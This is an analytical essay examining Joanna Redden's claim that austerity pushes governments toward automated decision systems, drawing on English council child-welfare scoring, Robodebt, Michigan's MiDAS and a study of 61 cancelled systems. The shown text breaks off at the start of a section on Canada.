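# Joanna Redden's argument that austerity drives the automation of public services

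## What Redden claims about budget cuts and automation

Joanna Redden is a media scholar who studies how governments collect data about people and use it to run public services. Since the mid-2010s she has argued, alone and with colleagues, that public spending cuts help push governments towards predictive and automated systems, that shortages of money and staff affect the harm those systems do, and that the systems can in turn strengthen the case for further cuts. Her evidence comes mainly from English councils (the elected local bodies that run services such as child protection and social care), the Canadian government, and 61 systems that public bodies in several countries paused or cancelled.

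Redden came to the subject from the study of poverty. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy's profile page, *Joanna Redden*, lists early work as a reporter and as a researcher in documentary television and politics, and a 2014 book on poverty, news and new media. She earned her doctorate at Goldsmiths, University of London, and co-founded the Data Justice Lab, according to Western University's staff page, *Joanna Redden*. The Lab is a research unit at Cardiff University that studies data use from the standpoint of social justice. Redden taught at the University of Calgary before Cardiff, then moved to Western University in Ontario, though her 2020 articles still give her Cardiff address.

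### The systems in question

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, define automated decision systems as technical systems "designed to help or replace human decision making". In her foreword to the report, Sarah Davidson, chief executive of the foundation Carnegie UK, gives the everyday example of the system behind a medical advice line. Because the definition includes systems that "help", it covers software that only advises a social worker as well as software that sends out debt notices by itself.

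Some of these systems use predictive analytics, which applies statistical models to past data to estimate what a person or family may do or suffer. The output is often a risk score, a number or alert that shows how likely someone is to come to harm or cause it. *Datafied child welfare services* (Redden, Dencik and Warne, 2020) reports that Bristol City Council developed a score for the risk of sexual exploitation and applied it to all the young people in the city. A data warehouse joins records on the same people from several services in one database, and it doesn't have to predict anything. As of 2016, Manchester's data warehouse joined 16 datasets so that caseworkers could look up a family's history in one place.

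Redden and her co-authors often group all of these together as "data systems". That is reasonable in a survey, but the differences matter for an argument about automation. If a council built a data warehouse to save money, we know why it linked its records, but not whether it automated any decisions.

### What happened to council funding after 2010

English councils are funded by central government grants, council tax (a local tax on homes), a share of the business rates that firms pay on their premises, and fees. Austerity, a sustained policy of cutting public spending, began in 2010 under a Conservative-led government and sharply reduced the grants. In *Predictive Analytics and Child Welfare*, Redden (2020) says that central funding fell by nearly a third after adjusting for inflation. She takes this figure from a 2015 study by the economists David Innes and Gemma Tetlow, so it covers only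 the first years of austerity.

A cut to grants hurts most where a council depends on them. If one council gets 60p of every pound from grants and another gets 30p, losing a third of the grant costs the first 20p in the pound and the second 10p. The second will usually also have a richer tax base to make up the loss. Real cuts were not uniform, but Redden reports that the poorest councils, in the northern cities and the eastern boroughs of London, also took the heaviest losses and could not raise other revenue as wealthier councils did. Demand for their services rose over the same period.

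For children's services, Redden, Dencik and Warne cite a 2018 report for the Children's Commissioner for England, which found a 20 percent cut in real terms over ten years. That figure covers one service, so it measures something different from the fall of nearly a third in one source of income. Both figures describe the 2010s, not what councils receive now. They also cite research suggesting that many councils tried to shield poorer residents for as long as they could. Even so, some had to reduce early help, the support families get before a crisis, to keep paying for the services that step in after one. A manager in that position has an obvious use for a tool that promises to identify the families most in need.

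### Five texts, 2015 to 2022

In *Big Data as System of Knowledge*, Redden (2015) asked how Canadian government departments were using data analysis and linked that use to neoliberalism. By this she means a way of governing that favours markets, a smaller state, and individual over collective responsibility. She based the chapter on a small set of interviews and called it an early sketch.

In a later, much larger project, Dencik, Hintz, Redden and a fourth author set out to record which data systems British public bodies were using. For *Data Scores as Governance* (2018), they sent 423 freedom of information requests, interviewed 17 practitioners and wrote six case studies. They observed that councils were building data warehouses "particularly as Councils struggle to respond to austerity measures".

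Redden published two articles on child welfare in 2020. She wrote one with Lina Dencik and Harry Warne, who had also co-written the 2018 report with her. They compared the systems of three English councils and examined what had shaped each one. In the other, which she wrote alone, she reviewed the research on predictive analytics in child welfare and sorted the risks into five groups: lack of transparency, bias, inaccuracy, stigma, and the limits of the data. In 2022, Redden, Jessica Brand, Ina Sander and Warne examined why governments had given up certain systems.

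In her solo 2020 article, Redden states the link between austerity and adoption in the introduction, as background to a review of something else, and the 2022 report introduces it in much the same way. She makes the case most fully in her article with Dencik and Warne. Their method comes from the geographer Rob Kitchin, who treats a data system as an "assemblage" of software, people, laws, money and ideas, and examines what went into it. They classify austerity as a "system of thought" and put government funding incentives under "political economy". This kind of study can establish that austerity was among the influences on a system, but it has no step for measuring how much each influence contributed.

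### Three claims

Redden and her co-authors often run three claims together, sometimes within a page:

- Cuts lead governments to adopt these systems.
- Scarcity shapes the harm that follows.
- The systems make further cuts easier to justify.

Redden's claims need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others. For example, a council might buy a risk-scoring system to save money without harming anyone, and a well-funded ministry might harm thousands of people with a system it wanted for other reasons.

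Redden varies in how strongly she links councils' adoption of these systems to austerity. In her solo article she writes that British councils are introducing predictive analytics "in part as a response to austerity policies". With Dencik and Warne she goes further and writes that the three English systems "can be traced to" the financial crisis and the austerity programme. In that article they also use the phrase "driving force" about austerity, but there they are reporting how government documents and company marketing describe the pressure on councils, which their interviewees also stressed. In their own voice they apply the phrase to the Troubled Families Programme, a government scheme that paid councils to identify and work with families who met set criteria. Elsewhere they write that councils introduced the systems only "in part" in response to that scheme.

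Redden and colleagues are even more cautious in the 2022 report. They write that governments often adopt automated systems "in contexts where" agencies face "resource constraints and cuts to services", which describes the setting but not a cause. They also mention a wish to experiment alongside the wish to cut costs. The report's bluntest sentence, that policymakers "are turning to technology to cut costs", is from Davidson's foreword.

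The claim about adoption is true only if councils would have taken up fewer of these systems, or taken them up later, had their budgets held. One would then expect adoption to rise after 2010, to rise fastest where the cuts went deepest, and officials to cite savings as a reason without being prompted. Redden, Dencik and Warne themselves describe how, in the early 2000s, inquiries into child abuse tragedies led to new information systems for children's services, including ContactPoint, a database of all children. Austerity therefore cannot explain why English authorities began pooling children's records, though it might explain why the practice spread or why councils began using it to ration services. The version hedged with "in part" requires only that cuts were one real reason among several, so it is probably right but also less informative.

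Some of the harm these systems do has little to do with money. A false positive, a person or family that a system wrongly flags, comes from the model and its data, so a rich council's model would produce false positives too. Scarcity matters when someone has to act on the flag. In her solo article, Redden cites a concern from US research that caseworkers who lack the training to interpret a score, and who have no services to offer the family, may place the child in care because they have no other way to reduce the risk. In an office with time and money, the same score might lead to a home visit.

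A comparison of similar systems in well-staffed and badly staffed agencies would establish this claim if it found more or worse harm in the badly staffed ones. Failing that, it would help to have cases where a shortage removed a particular safeguard, such as a trial before launch or an official who checks each flag, and its absence led to damage. Showing that a system did harm and that its agency was short of money would not be enough. Redden's language is mostly careful here. She writes that councils bring in the systems "with good intentions, and as a result of scarcity", and that they "can" have unintended consequences.

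The claim that the systems make further cuts easier to justify is the most ambitious of the three and the hardest to state precisely. In the Canadian chapter, Redden writes that decision making based on big data "may reinforce" neoliberal calls for cuts. In their article, Redden, Dencik and Warne write that the technologies "can be said to perpetuate and further legitimate" neoliberal ways of thinking, but in the conclusion they state without qualification that using data systems to target services reinforces those ways of thinking. The 2022 report makes a more practical claim, that governments could use the systems in ways that "facilitate cuts to services", and attributes this concern to Philip Alston, a former United Nations rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights.

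The argument starts from the records in council databases, which include a child's absences from school but not, in the same file, what the school lost when its budget shrank. Dencik and colleagues warn that systems built on such data could measure the effect of school absences "but not the impact of school cuts". Officials who rely on a model built on these records can trace trouble only to the family, since the records contain little else, and they have less reason to ask what the withdrawal of a service did. Councils can also use a ranking of families by need to restrict help to those at the top, which Redden, Dencik and Warne describe as narrowing the scope of social policy.

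Each step is plausible, but that does not show that anyone has cut a budget because of such reasoning. The practical form of the claim needs an example of a government that defended a particular cut by pointing to one of these systems and got the cut through more easily as a result. Neither the Canadian chapter nor the article on the three councils identifies one. In a looser form, the claim is that officials who work with scores gradually come to see poverty as a failing of individuals. Budget documents could not confirm or refute that, and a fair test would need interviews with the same officials before and after a system was introduced. The nearest thing to direct evidence is a passage in which Dencik and colleagues cite studies of people whose care and benefits shrank sharply after agencies introduced data analytics. But a faulty calculation, or a cut that ministers had already decided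 on, could also explain those losses, so they do not show that a system persuaded anyone to make cuts.

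## How cuts led English councils to score and link data on families

Redden's main evidence that cuts lead governments to adopt these systems comes from child welfare in England. She and her co-authors describe a series of steps, each of which gives a council a reason to take the next.

The process starts when a council loses funding while more families need help. To keep its crisis services running, the council reduces early help. Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services, warned in 2018 that this was a false economy, as Redden and colleagues note in their article on the three councils. Staff then have to choose which families to help. A school may know that a child is missing lessons and a landlord may know that the rent is late, but nobody sees both facts, so the council joins the records. Analysts can then look for patterns that preceded harm in past cases and use them to score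 other families. Companies offer to do this work and promise that it will save money.

A manager at Bristol's council told Dencik and colleagues, for their 2018 report, that the city's social services had "far too much traffic coming through". One of the council's data scientists had asked its ethics board how to choose from a list of 100 people when the team could work with only ten.

However, scarcity also gives a council a reason to avoid risk scores. Some Bristol staff asked why they should look for more vulnerable people when plenty were already coming to them. An overstretched council has good reason to rank the families who come to it, but less reason to search a whole city for others, as Bristol did. To justify the search, it has to expect that acting early will cost less than acting late. Hamza Yusuf, then head of finance at the London borough of Hackney, made a similar argument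 in a 2015 article with a title about using big data to "make savings". He wrote that a predictive model would help the council prevent cases from escalating into statutory social care. The fact that a finance chief made this case fits Redden's account well.

Such savings depend on the help families get after they are scored. Suppose a system costs £100,000 a year and each child who stays out of care saves the council £50,000. The council breaks even if it keeps two children out of care, before counting the cost of helping their families. If it has already cut its early help, it may have little to offer them.

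Vendors have promised that these systems would save councils money. Dencik and colleagues record a claim that a system from Xantura, a British data company, could save about £124,000 by automating screenings that people had done. Its promoters also said that councils would save by keeping children out of care. But at a local government event, Xantura listed failure to achieve the promised savings among the challenges of this work. Councils may well have bought these systems in the hope of saving money, whether or not they saved any.

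### How the researchers gathered their evidence

Of the 423 freedom of information requests behind the 2018 report, 20 concerned systems the researchers already knew about and 403 were general. By the end of October 2018, fewer than a quarter had succeeded, even though the researchers counted a one-line reply naming a single program as a success. Authorities answered another 173 requests by saying they had no such system, and 59 by saying they held no information. Dencik and colleagues warn that some of these authorities may not have recognised the terms in the request.

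The team later counted 53 councils that used predictive analytics, based on 328 replies. *The 'golden view'* (Dencik, Redden and colleagues, 2019) lists the systems by name, and few of them concern child welfare. Nineteen of the councils used Risk Based Verification, which decides how thoroughly staff should check a claim for housing or council tax benefit. Others named general software such as Tableau, which produces charts, and Bournemouth's entries include Mova and Scoot, which control traffic lights. Only four councils (Bristol, Hackney, Newham and Tower Hamlets) appear with a named system for judging the risk of harm to children, although a few entries don't name the system. The count therefore shows that some kind of prediction had spread through local government across the UK, but it is weak evidence of how many English councils scored families.

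For the child welfare article, the researchers interviewed five managers and developers who worked on the three councils' systems, and ten people from civil society organisations. The managers and developers were well placed to know why their councils wanted the systems, but they also had a reason to stress the cuts, since a shortage of money is an easy defence of a controversial project. The researchers could not get an interview with frontline staff in Manchester, and they interviewed no family chosen because a system had scored it.

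The researchers organised this material by asking how each part of Kitchin's "assemblage" had influenced the systems and the other parts.

### Bristol, Hackney and Manchester

All three councils linked records from several services, and the developers of all three systems said they wanted to share data more efficiently and save money. But the systems were quite different.

| | Bristol | Hackney | Manchester |
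|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | The council's own staff | Xantura, working with the consultancy Ernst & Young | IBM, with changes by the council |
| Records | 35 datasets on about 54,000 families | Data from several agencies, including schools, housing and police | 16 datasets as of 2016 |
| Prediction | A score for every young person's risk of sexual exploitation | An alert when a family passed a risk threshold | None for individual families |
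| Consent | Relied on legal duties instead | No direct notice and no way to opt out | Usually sought |

Bristol's analysts began with children who were confirmed victims of exploitation over the previous two or three years. They built a statistical profile of this group, then gave every young person in the database a score from 0 to 100 for how closely they matched it. The model included only signs of risk, such as missed school or domestic abuse, and nothing that might protect a child, such as a supportive grandparent. The council said it used the highest scores to allocate 243 cases to key workers in one year.

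Hackney's system sent social workers written reports on the families it ranked as most in need. The developers said it used data only on people already in contact with a service and hid their identities until an alert went out. Manchester's database saved caseworkers from having to phone other services and showed them how families were connected. Analysts there also built predictive models, including one to predict when a service would record a child as "in need", but the council said the analysts worked on anonymised extracts. Linked records can help to justify spending as well as rationing. The council used its data to estimate how many families would need an intensive therapy programme, as part of the case for investing in it.

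Money also affected how the councils acquired their systems. Bristol built its own, partly to avoid high maintenance costs and partly because its staff did not want to rely on a supplier's "black box" that they could not explain. Ernst & Young and London Councils, which represents the capital's boroughs, helped fund Hackney's pilot. Manchester bought a standard product and adapted it. A tight budget can explain each of these choices in hindsight, so we could not have used it to predict which one a council would make, or whether it would score families at all.

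### What has become of the systems

Hackney cancelled its pilot in late 2019. Redden and colleagues do not say why. They report that Tower Hamlets also tried and cancelled a similar Xantura system, and that Thurrock, in Essex, was still testing one. No later public review of Manchester's database has been found.

By June 2021, Bristol's model had flagged around 450 children as at risk of sexual exploitation, according to The Bristol Cable (2021), a local newspaper. The council shut the model down in May 2023, along with another that scored the risk of criminal exploitation. The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn't safeguarding* (2026), which cites a freedom of information disclosure for the date, reported that the council had found both models "not fit for operational use". The council's database is still running, with about 35 datasets on 55,000 families. Schools have used its data through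 an app since 2023.

A further Bristol Cable investigation, *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026), describes a review by the non-profit Social Finance. The reviewers found that the database could help child protection staff respond sooner, but they called the risk models its "weakest element". Staff told them that girls known to be victims of criminal exploitation did not show up in the results. Bristol had built the system itself to avoid a black box, but the reviewers could not find the models' source code or the variables behind them.

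It is also unclear how far the scores determined who got help. Gary Davies, who led the project, told the Cable that practitioners "weren't really using it", which is hard to reconcile with the council's earlier figure of 243 cases. Neither the council nor the police appears to hold records that explain the shutdown, but the review and the council's verdict point to poor performance. Nobody has suggested that Bristol stopped scoring children because its finances improved. Cuts may lead a council to try a risk score without giving it a reason to keep one that works badly.

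Family profiling has continued elsewhere. *Red flags! Parents’ Perspectives on data led policy and practice*, a recent paper, reports that Sentinel Partners supplies a significant number of English councils with tools to monitor families and predict problems. Xantura offers similar tools, and some councils use a commercial tracker that identifies low-income households and assesses their risks. Bristol still has a model that predicts which children may end up outside education, work and training. In February 2026, the Ministry of Justice announced that it would use machine learning to identify at-risk children for early intervention. It is not known whether family scoring has grown or shrunk overall, because there is no recent count to compare with the earlier list of councils.

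### The Troubled Families Programme

The Troubled Families Programme is another explanation for why councils linked their records. The government introduced it in 2012, partly in response to riots the year before, which ministers blamed on poor parenting. It allocated £448 million to the first phase, which ran until 2015, and £920 million to the second, which aimed to help 400,000 families by 2020. The second sum averages £2,300 per family. To receive money, councils had to identify eligible families and then show lasting improvements in their lives.

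In the second phase, a family had to meet at least two of six criteria:

- parents or children involved in crime or anti-social behaviour
- children who did not attend school regularly
- children who needed help or had a child protection plan
- adults out of work or at risk of financial exclusion, or young people at risk of being out of work
- domestic violence and abuse
- parents or children with a range of health problems

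These criteria allow 15 pairs, and for many of them no single service holds all the evidence. A school knows who is absent and the police know who has been arrested, so a council looking for families with both problems has to match the two sets of records. It also has to keep tracking the family to prove that things improved. Redden and colleagues conclude that the programme "requires and compels" councils to collect and combine as much data as possible.

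The dates and the councils' own explanations support that conclusion for linked records. Manchester bought its IBM software in 2012 as part of its work on the programme, and Bristol first set up its data warehouse in response to the programme. The connection to risk scores is weaker. Most of the criteria describe problems a family already has, so a council could find eligible families by matching records without predicting anything, as Manchester did. Bristol's staff turned to prediction only after building the warehouse, when they began to ask what else they could do with it.

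This evidence poses a problem for the argument about austerity. Councils linked their records to meet the conditions of new funding, which a council with a healthy budget might also have wanted. Redden and her co-authors answer that councils signed up "in a wider context of severe budget cuts". On this view, a council that has lost much of its general funding can't afford to turn down a grant, even one that requires it to reorganise its data.

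That is a reasonable answer, but testing it requires comparing councils with small and large cuts, which the researchers do not do. If both groups joined equally readily, the cuts did not decide who took part. The cuts might still have affected how hard councils worked to find eligible families. One could check this by comparing how many families each council claimed for.

The programme does fit a broader version of the argument, which concerns who controls public money as well as how much of it there is. The same government cut the money that councils could spend as they chose and offered them other money for a purpose it had set. Together, these policies gave ministers more influence over what councils did. The three case studies support this broader version better than the idea that councils turned to data simply because they were short of funds.

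### Older databases, and councils that did without

ContactPoint followed the inquiries into child abuse and came before austerity. The same reforms also brought in the Integrated Children's System, which recorded what professionals had done in each case, and the Common Assessment Framework, a standard assessment form.

Child deaths were still a motive for sharing data after 2010. Hackney's developers told Dencik and colleagues about Victoria Climbié and Baby P, two children who died after abuse that several agencies had failed to stop. Camden council used its database mainly to detect fraud, but a former employee said that vulnerable people had died because information was not shared. The company Xantura began in 2008, before austerity, and around 2010 it tested an early-warning index of people at risk of abuse by neighbourhood gangs, after the deaths of a woman and her daughter who had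 suffered years of harassment.

Fear of another child's death could lead even a well-funded council to link its records, though this fear explains rationing less well. Cuts can also add to this fear, because a manager who has lost staff may worry more about missing a child in danger.

Nearly every English council lost funding, but only some scored families. Others only linked their records, and many told the researchers that they had no such system. Because the cuts were so widespread, they could explain why adoption rose across the country, but they can't explain why Hackney scored families and Manchester did not. To explain that difference, the researchers would have had to compare councils that adopted a system with similar councils that did not, but they studied only adopters.

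The list of 53 councils allows a rough check of Redden's argument. Four have named systems for judging risks to children, and three of these, Hackney, Newham and Tower Hamlets, are in the part of London where she says cuts fell hardest. Her argument would predict this, but all three also had many poor families in need of help, and all three tried the same company's product, which had funding from a London-wide scheme. Redden also names the northern cities as hardest hit, but Manchester, one of those cities, did not score families. Four councils are too few to separate the effect of the cuts from the effects of poverty, location and a persuasive supplier.

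### What other researchers conclude

Other researchers have linked cuts to these systems, though mostly without testing the link themselves. In *Pre-problem families*, Edwards, Gillies and colleagues (2024) write that child welfare authorities turned to algorithmic systems because they were short of money and were offered new funding and the promise of savings. This is close to Redden's view but gives new funding a clear role of its own. However, they support the claim by citing Redden, Dencik and Warne's article and their own earlier work. The paper's new evidence comes from nine focus groups and 23 interviews with parents, who could say how they felt about prediction but not why a council had bought it.

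*Red flags!* draws on the same project but opens with a stronger claim, that governments "slashed welfare funding and service provision to invest instead" in data-led tools. This implies that they deliberately moved money from services to technology, while Redden mostly describes councils trying to cope with cuts they did not choose. The research for *Red flags!* included separate freedom of information requests to every UK local authority and searches for contracts, funding streams and company case studies. It provides good independent evidence that these tools are in use, but it does not show that the money for them came out of family services.

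In *Datafication of government*, Titus (2023) studied data-driven social services through fieldwork in 2020 and 2021. Titus treats the growing use of data as a process that followed the digitalisation of government, and also examines administrators' everyday interest in making work flow more smoothly. If this account is right, councils would probably have linked and analysed their records eventually, even with stable budgets. Austerity could still have brought the change forward and made rationing one of its main uses.

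## How scarcity shapes the harm that automated systems do

Redden and her co-authors argue that a shortage of staff and services changes how risk scores affect families. Some families get no help because they score too low, while others face an investigation when they need support. Agencies may also skip checking whether a system is accurate, or leave the people accused to prove it wrong.

### Who gets help, and what kind

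In their article on the three councils, Redden and colleagues argue that targeting moves services away from a welfare state "designed to ensure rights". A right to help covers everyone who meets the conditions, whereas a ranking covers only as many people as the budget allows. If a council ranks 500 families and can support 50, the family in 51st place gets nothing, though it may need help almost as much as the family above it. Most of that harm comes from the shortage of places, because the council would turn away 450 families however it chose them. If the scores are inaccurate, it also turns away some families who need help more than those it supports.

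In 2011 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions recommended that councils use Risk Based Verification to concentrate staff time on the riskier benefit claims. Redden and colleagues reported in 2022 that North Tyneside's system had marked low-risk claims as high-risk, which delayed them, and that in most cases staff could not find out why. Bristol stopped using its version in 2020, partly because it had caught very few fraudulent claims and had saved less work than the council expected.

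In child protection, the more serious fear is that children will go into care because nothing else is available. The US agencies Redden cites also feared a vicious circle, in which more children in care would strain the system further and add to caseloads. These were concerns about what might happen, and Redden gives no count of children removed for this reason.

In Los Angeles County, high risk scores often led to no action. Michael Nash, who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, reviewed the county's tools in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (2017) after an 11-year-old boy died. An older risk assessment had rated the boy's family as high-risk in four investigations. Nash also reported on 1,211 children whose cases had ended in death, near-death or another critical incident. Among those with high or very high scores, staff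 had opened a case for 304 of 471 children when investigators confirmed the allegation, but for only 5 of 167 when they did not.

County policy probably explains much of that gap, because it barred staff from opening a case without a confirmed allegation. The policy seems to have mattered more than a shortage of money, although caseworkers also complained of too little training, which a bigger budget might have fixed.

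A score can also make decisions fairer. In a 2026 study, Rittenhouse found that a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reduced the gap between Black and White children in how often staff investigated referrals and removed children from home. This is a reason not to assume that scores make removals more unjust, though it doesn't show what caseworkers do when services run out.

### What a 96 percent false-alarm rate means for a small team

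Redden's most striking figure on inaccuracy comes from Church and Fairchild's *In Search of a Silver Bullet* (2017), which reported that a Los Angeles model gave a false alarm 96 percent of the time. The software company SAS built the model, AURA (Approach to Understanding Risk Assessment), to identify children at high risk of abuse. Redden describes it as "used" in the county's children's services, but the county never applied it to live cases. The child welfare advocate Richard Wexler explained in *LA County Nixes Alarmingly Unreliable “Predictive Analytics” Foster Care Scheme* that SAS ran it on past reports of abuse and looked at what had happened to those families.

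In the article on the three councils, Redden and colleagues write that AURA was "falsely flagging people 96 percent of the time". The figure is almost certainly the share of flagged children who were flagged wrongly, although the wording could be read as a share of all families. Wexler quotes the county's own counts, which show that AURA flagged 171 children correctly and 3,829 wrongly, so 95.7 percent of its 4,000 flags were wrong.

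LAist, a local news outlet, reported the much more flattering claim that AURA had accurately identified the most serious cases 76 percent of the time. Both figures can be true if the 76 percent is the share of serious cases that the model caught. A supporter writing in The Chronicle of Social Change, in *Supervisors Are Right to Push L.A. County on Replacing SDM*, judged the test by the 10 percent of referrals with the highest scores. If that tenth contained 76 percent of the serious cases, AURA found 7.6 times as many as a random tenth would. Most of its flags were still wrong because serious abuse is rare.

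If a model as accurate as AURA raised 1,000 flags, about 43 would be right and 957 wrong. A hypothetical team that could visit 200 families a year would have three or four people, based on the workload at Los Angeles County DCFS, the county's child welfare department. It reported that about 750 emergency workers completed 43,505 investigations in 2021, or 58 each. If the team picked flagged families at random, it would reach about 9 of the 43 children in danger and find nothing wrong in 191 homes. It would miss the other 34 children, and 766 families would keep a false flag that nobody had checked.

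A team five times as large could reach all 43 children and correct every false flag, but it would also investigate another 766 families unnecessarily. More money would therefore replace one kind of harm with another, though most people would accept that exchange if it saved 34 children. A stretched agency might want even a poor model because, on the assumptions above, a team that visited 200 referrals at random, without any flags, would reach only about one child in danger.

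Flags that no one checks can do lasting damage. Redden warns that a digital label can follow people from one service to another, and asks how someone who has turned their life around would get it removed. False flags can also create scarcity. According to Wexler, Nash pointed out that AURA's errors would further overload the system.

### Finding out whether a system works

An agency has to follow up on its flags to learn how they affect families. The company that developed Hackney's system told Redden and her colleagues that it could validate its model, but that councils lacked baselines, or records of how things stood before the system arrived. Without baselines, nobody could tell whether an alert had made a difference. The researchers also heard that such an assessment would take a lot of resources. Manchester is in one of the areas where Redden says cuts fell hardest, yet it paid to measure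 the effects of its work with families. A shortage of resources makes it easy for councils to skip evaluation, but they still have some choice.

Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg spent four years and about €500,000 testing PRECOBS, a system that predicts burglaries. In their 2022 report, Redden and colleagues praise the police for seeking an independent evaluation. The evaluation found that the system was only moderately effective in cities and did little in rural areas, and the state decided to spend the money on other police work. An agency with no money for a trial like this could pay for a weak system for years.

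Los Angeles County DCFS has also studied the risk tool it adopted after AURA. *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* reported significant improvements in child safety at three pilot offices between August 2021 and December 2023. The department was evaluating its own tool, though it worked with outside researchers.

### The 61 cancelled systems

For the 2022 report, Redden and colleagues looked for automated decision systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. They found 61 by asking experts for examples and searching news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. Thirty-three were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 in the rest of Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. They wrote 12 case studies, four each on child welfare, fraud detection and policing, and interviewed 23 people.

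Policing and law accounted for 32 of the systems, and welfare and benefits for 12. Five concerned child protection, four education, three immigration and two finance, with one each in border control, health and smart cities. Agencies stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive.

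The researchers also recorded why each system had ended, often with several reasons for one system:

| Reason | Systems |
|---|---|
| Official doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
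| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

These counts show that many systems reached the public before anyone stopped them, and that outsiders often helped to expose the problems. They show much less about scarcity, because the researchers coded the reasons for cancelling each system but not the reasons for adopting it, and did not compare the agencies' budgets or staffing. The researchers also looked for systems that had run into trouble, so the list can't show how often automated systems fail.

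The large share of policing cases makes the list even less useful for an argument about cuts. Facial recognition accounts for 17 of the 32, and many of those entries are city bans on a technology that the local police may never have used. Federal grants supported two of the Los Angeles police's prediction programmes, and PredPol, the company behind one of them, at first offered its software free in exchange for crime data. Even child welfare agencies sometimes adopt prediction for reasons other than money. ASPE, a research office in the US health department, found that agencies had turned to it after "an unfortunate event" or an order to improve their performance.

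### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two of the fraud case studies show what can happen when an agency removes staff checks. Until 2016, Australia's benefits agency, Centrelink, compared the earnings people had reported with tax office records, and staff looked into any mismatch. That year the government began to rely on averaged income and let the system, which critics called Robodebt, send debt notices automatically.

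Averaging income over a year creates false debts for people whose income varies. If a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. She then seems to have hidden earnings while on benefits, even though she reported everything correctly.

The number of notices rose from 20,000 a year to, at one point, 20,000 a week. People had 21 days to correct a mismatch, but some letters went to old addresses, and the people they were meant for first heard of the debt from a collector. Challenging a debt could mean finding payslips from years before and spending hours trying to reach an official by phone. The government had passed the work of checking from paid staff to people on low incomes.

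In November 2019, in a case brought by Victoria Legal Aid, the Australian government conceded that a A$2,500 debt was unlawful because it relied on averaging. It later admitted that almost 400,000 people had paid 470,000 debts they did not owe. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million, an average of about A$1,500 per debt, and that November it settled a class action for A$1.2 billion. These figures come from Redden and colleagues, who published before the royal commission on Robodebt reported. Redden and colleagues do not give the savings the government expected, which would help show how far money drove the decision.

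Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) in October 2013. MiDAS averaged earnings over three months, so a person who worked 20 hours one week and none the next could look dishonest. The system sent a notice to the claimant's account with the agency, which many people no longer had reason to check. If they did not reply within ten days, the agency could demand the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, or $5,000 in total for an alleged overpayment of $1,000. The state could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

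The agency later acknowledged that its staff had not reviewed most of the cases between 2013 and 2015. According to the 2022 report, state auditors found 40,000 false fraud cases and an error rate of 93 percent. They also found that the agency had ignored 96 percent of the people who phoned it. Some wrongly accused people went bankrupt or lost their homes. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in September 2015, and a January 2017 court settlement formally required it to do so. Claimants were still suing for compensation when the report came out.

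MiDAS also brought in money. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million in the 2010–11 financial year to $68.8 million in September 2014, though some of that growth may have come before MiDAS. In 2015, legislators allowed the state to spend the fund on other things. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, argued that the size of the penalty gave the state a strong incentive to find fraud.

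### Treating poverty as a personal risk

Redden's third claim is that these systems help to justify a smaller state because they present poverty as an individual risk. This is partly due to the choice of data. Redden cites the researcher Virginia Eubanks, who found that a quarter of the variables in Allegheny County's model were direct measures of poverty. The data also left out families who used private services, so a poorer parent whose visits to a public counsellor are recorded can look riskier than a parent with the same problems who pays a private therapist.

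Redden notes that council records leave out school cuts, as well as the benefits of Sure Start, an English programme for young children and their parents, and the harm done by cutting it. In their article on the three councils, Redden and colleagues argue that officials who rely on such scores act on what might happen without asking what would cause it.

In linking automation to budgets, the 2022 report draws on former UN rapporteur Philip Alston's concern that automated systems could make cuts easier. Alston examined governments' use of digital technology to run welfare in his 2019 report to the UN General Assembly, and warned that they risked stumbling into a "digital welfare dystopia". He also objected that screening everyone who applies for a benefit reverses the presumption of innocence. Redden and colleagues add that governments do not send people automatic notices of tax evasion or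 insider trading and then leave them to prove their innocence.

Robodebt and MiDAS are good evidence for the objection about innocence, but they took money directly from claimants, and neither shows that a system persuaded anyone to accept a smaller welfare state. Governments can also argue that automation protects the welfare state. Dutch officials defended SyRI, a system that searched linked records for signs of fraud, as a way to maintain support for social security, though campaigners believed its purpose was to save money. In 2020 a court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated human rights. If the officials were sincere, they wanted the system to protect the welfare state, so the use of such a system does not by itself show whether a government intends to shrink the welfare state or preserve it.

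### Would more money have prevented the harm?

Some of these harms would have happened in a well-funded agency too. Averaging gives wrong answers whatever the budget. Michigan had up to $69.5 million for MiDAS, part of it from federal stimulus funds, but Redden and colleagues found no sign that anyone had tested the system before its launch. They also cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that facial recognition misidentified women and people of colour far more often than white men. Extra staff might catch some of those errors but would not make the software less biased.

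Robodebt also differs from the English cases because a national government that controlled its own budget chose to pursue claimants for money, whereas an English council that ranks families after losing its grant is coping with ministers' decision. Robodebt therefore shows what a government may do to recover money, but it is weak evidence of how public bodies behave when someone else cuts their funds.

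Redden can reply that scarcity can make a harm worse without causing it. Someone with savings can pay a false debt of A$1,500 and dispute it later, while someone on benefits may miss the rent. A well-staffed office can also correct a mistake before it reaches a debt collector, as staff had a chance to do under Australia's old system. Michigan's claimants might have fared better if someone had answered the phone. This is the most convincing form of her argument about harm, but it doesn't establish what caused the shortage of staff. Michigan may have had too few to begin with, or MiDAS may have produced so many accusations that no ordinary office could have handled the calls.

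## Evidence from Canada, and whether tight budgets speed or slow automation

Redden first linked tight public budgets to data analysis in her work on Canada, where she also found some of the clearest evidence against the link. A consultant told her that a shortage of money was pushing officials towards data analysis, but public servants said the shortage was holding them back.

### What officials and consultants told Redden

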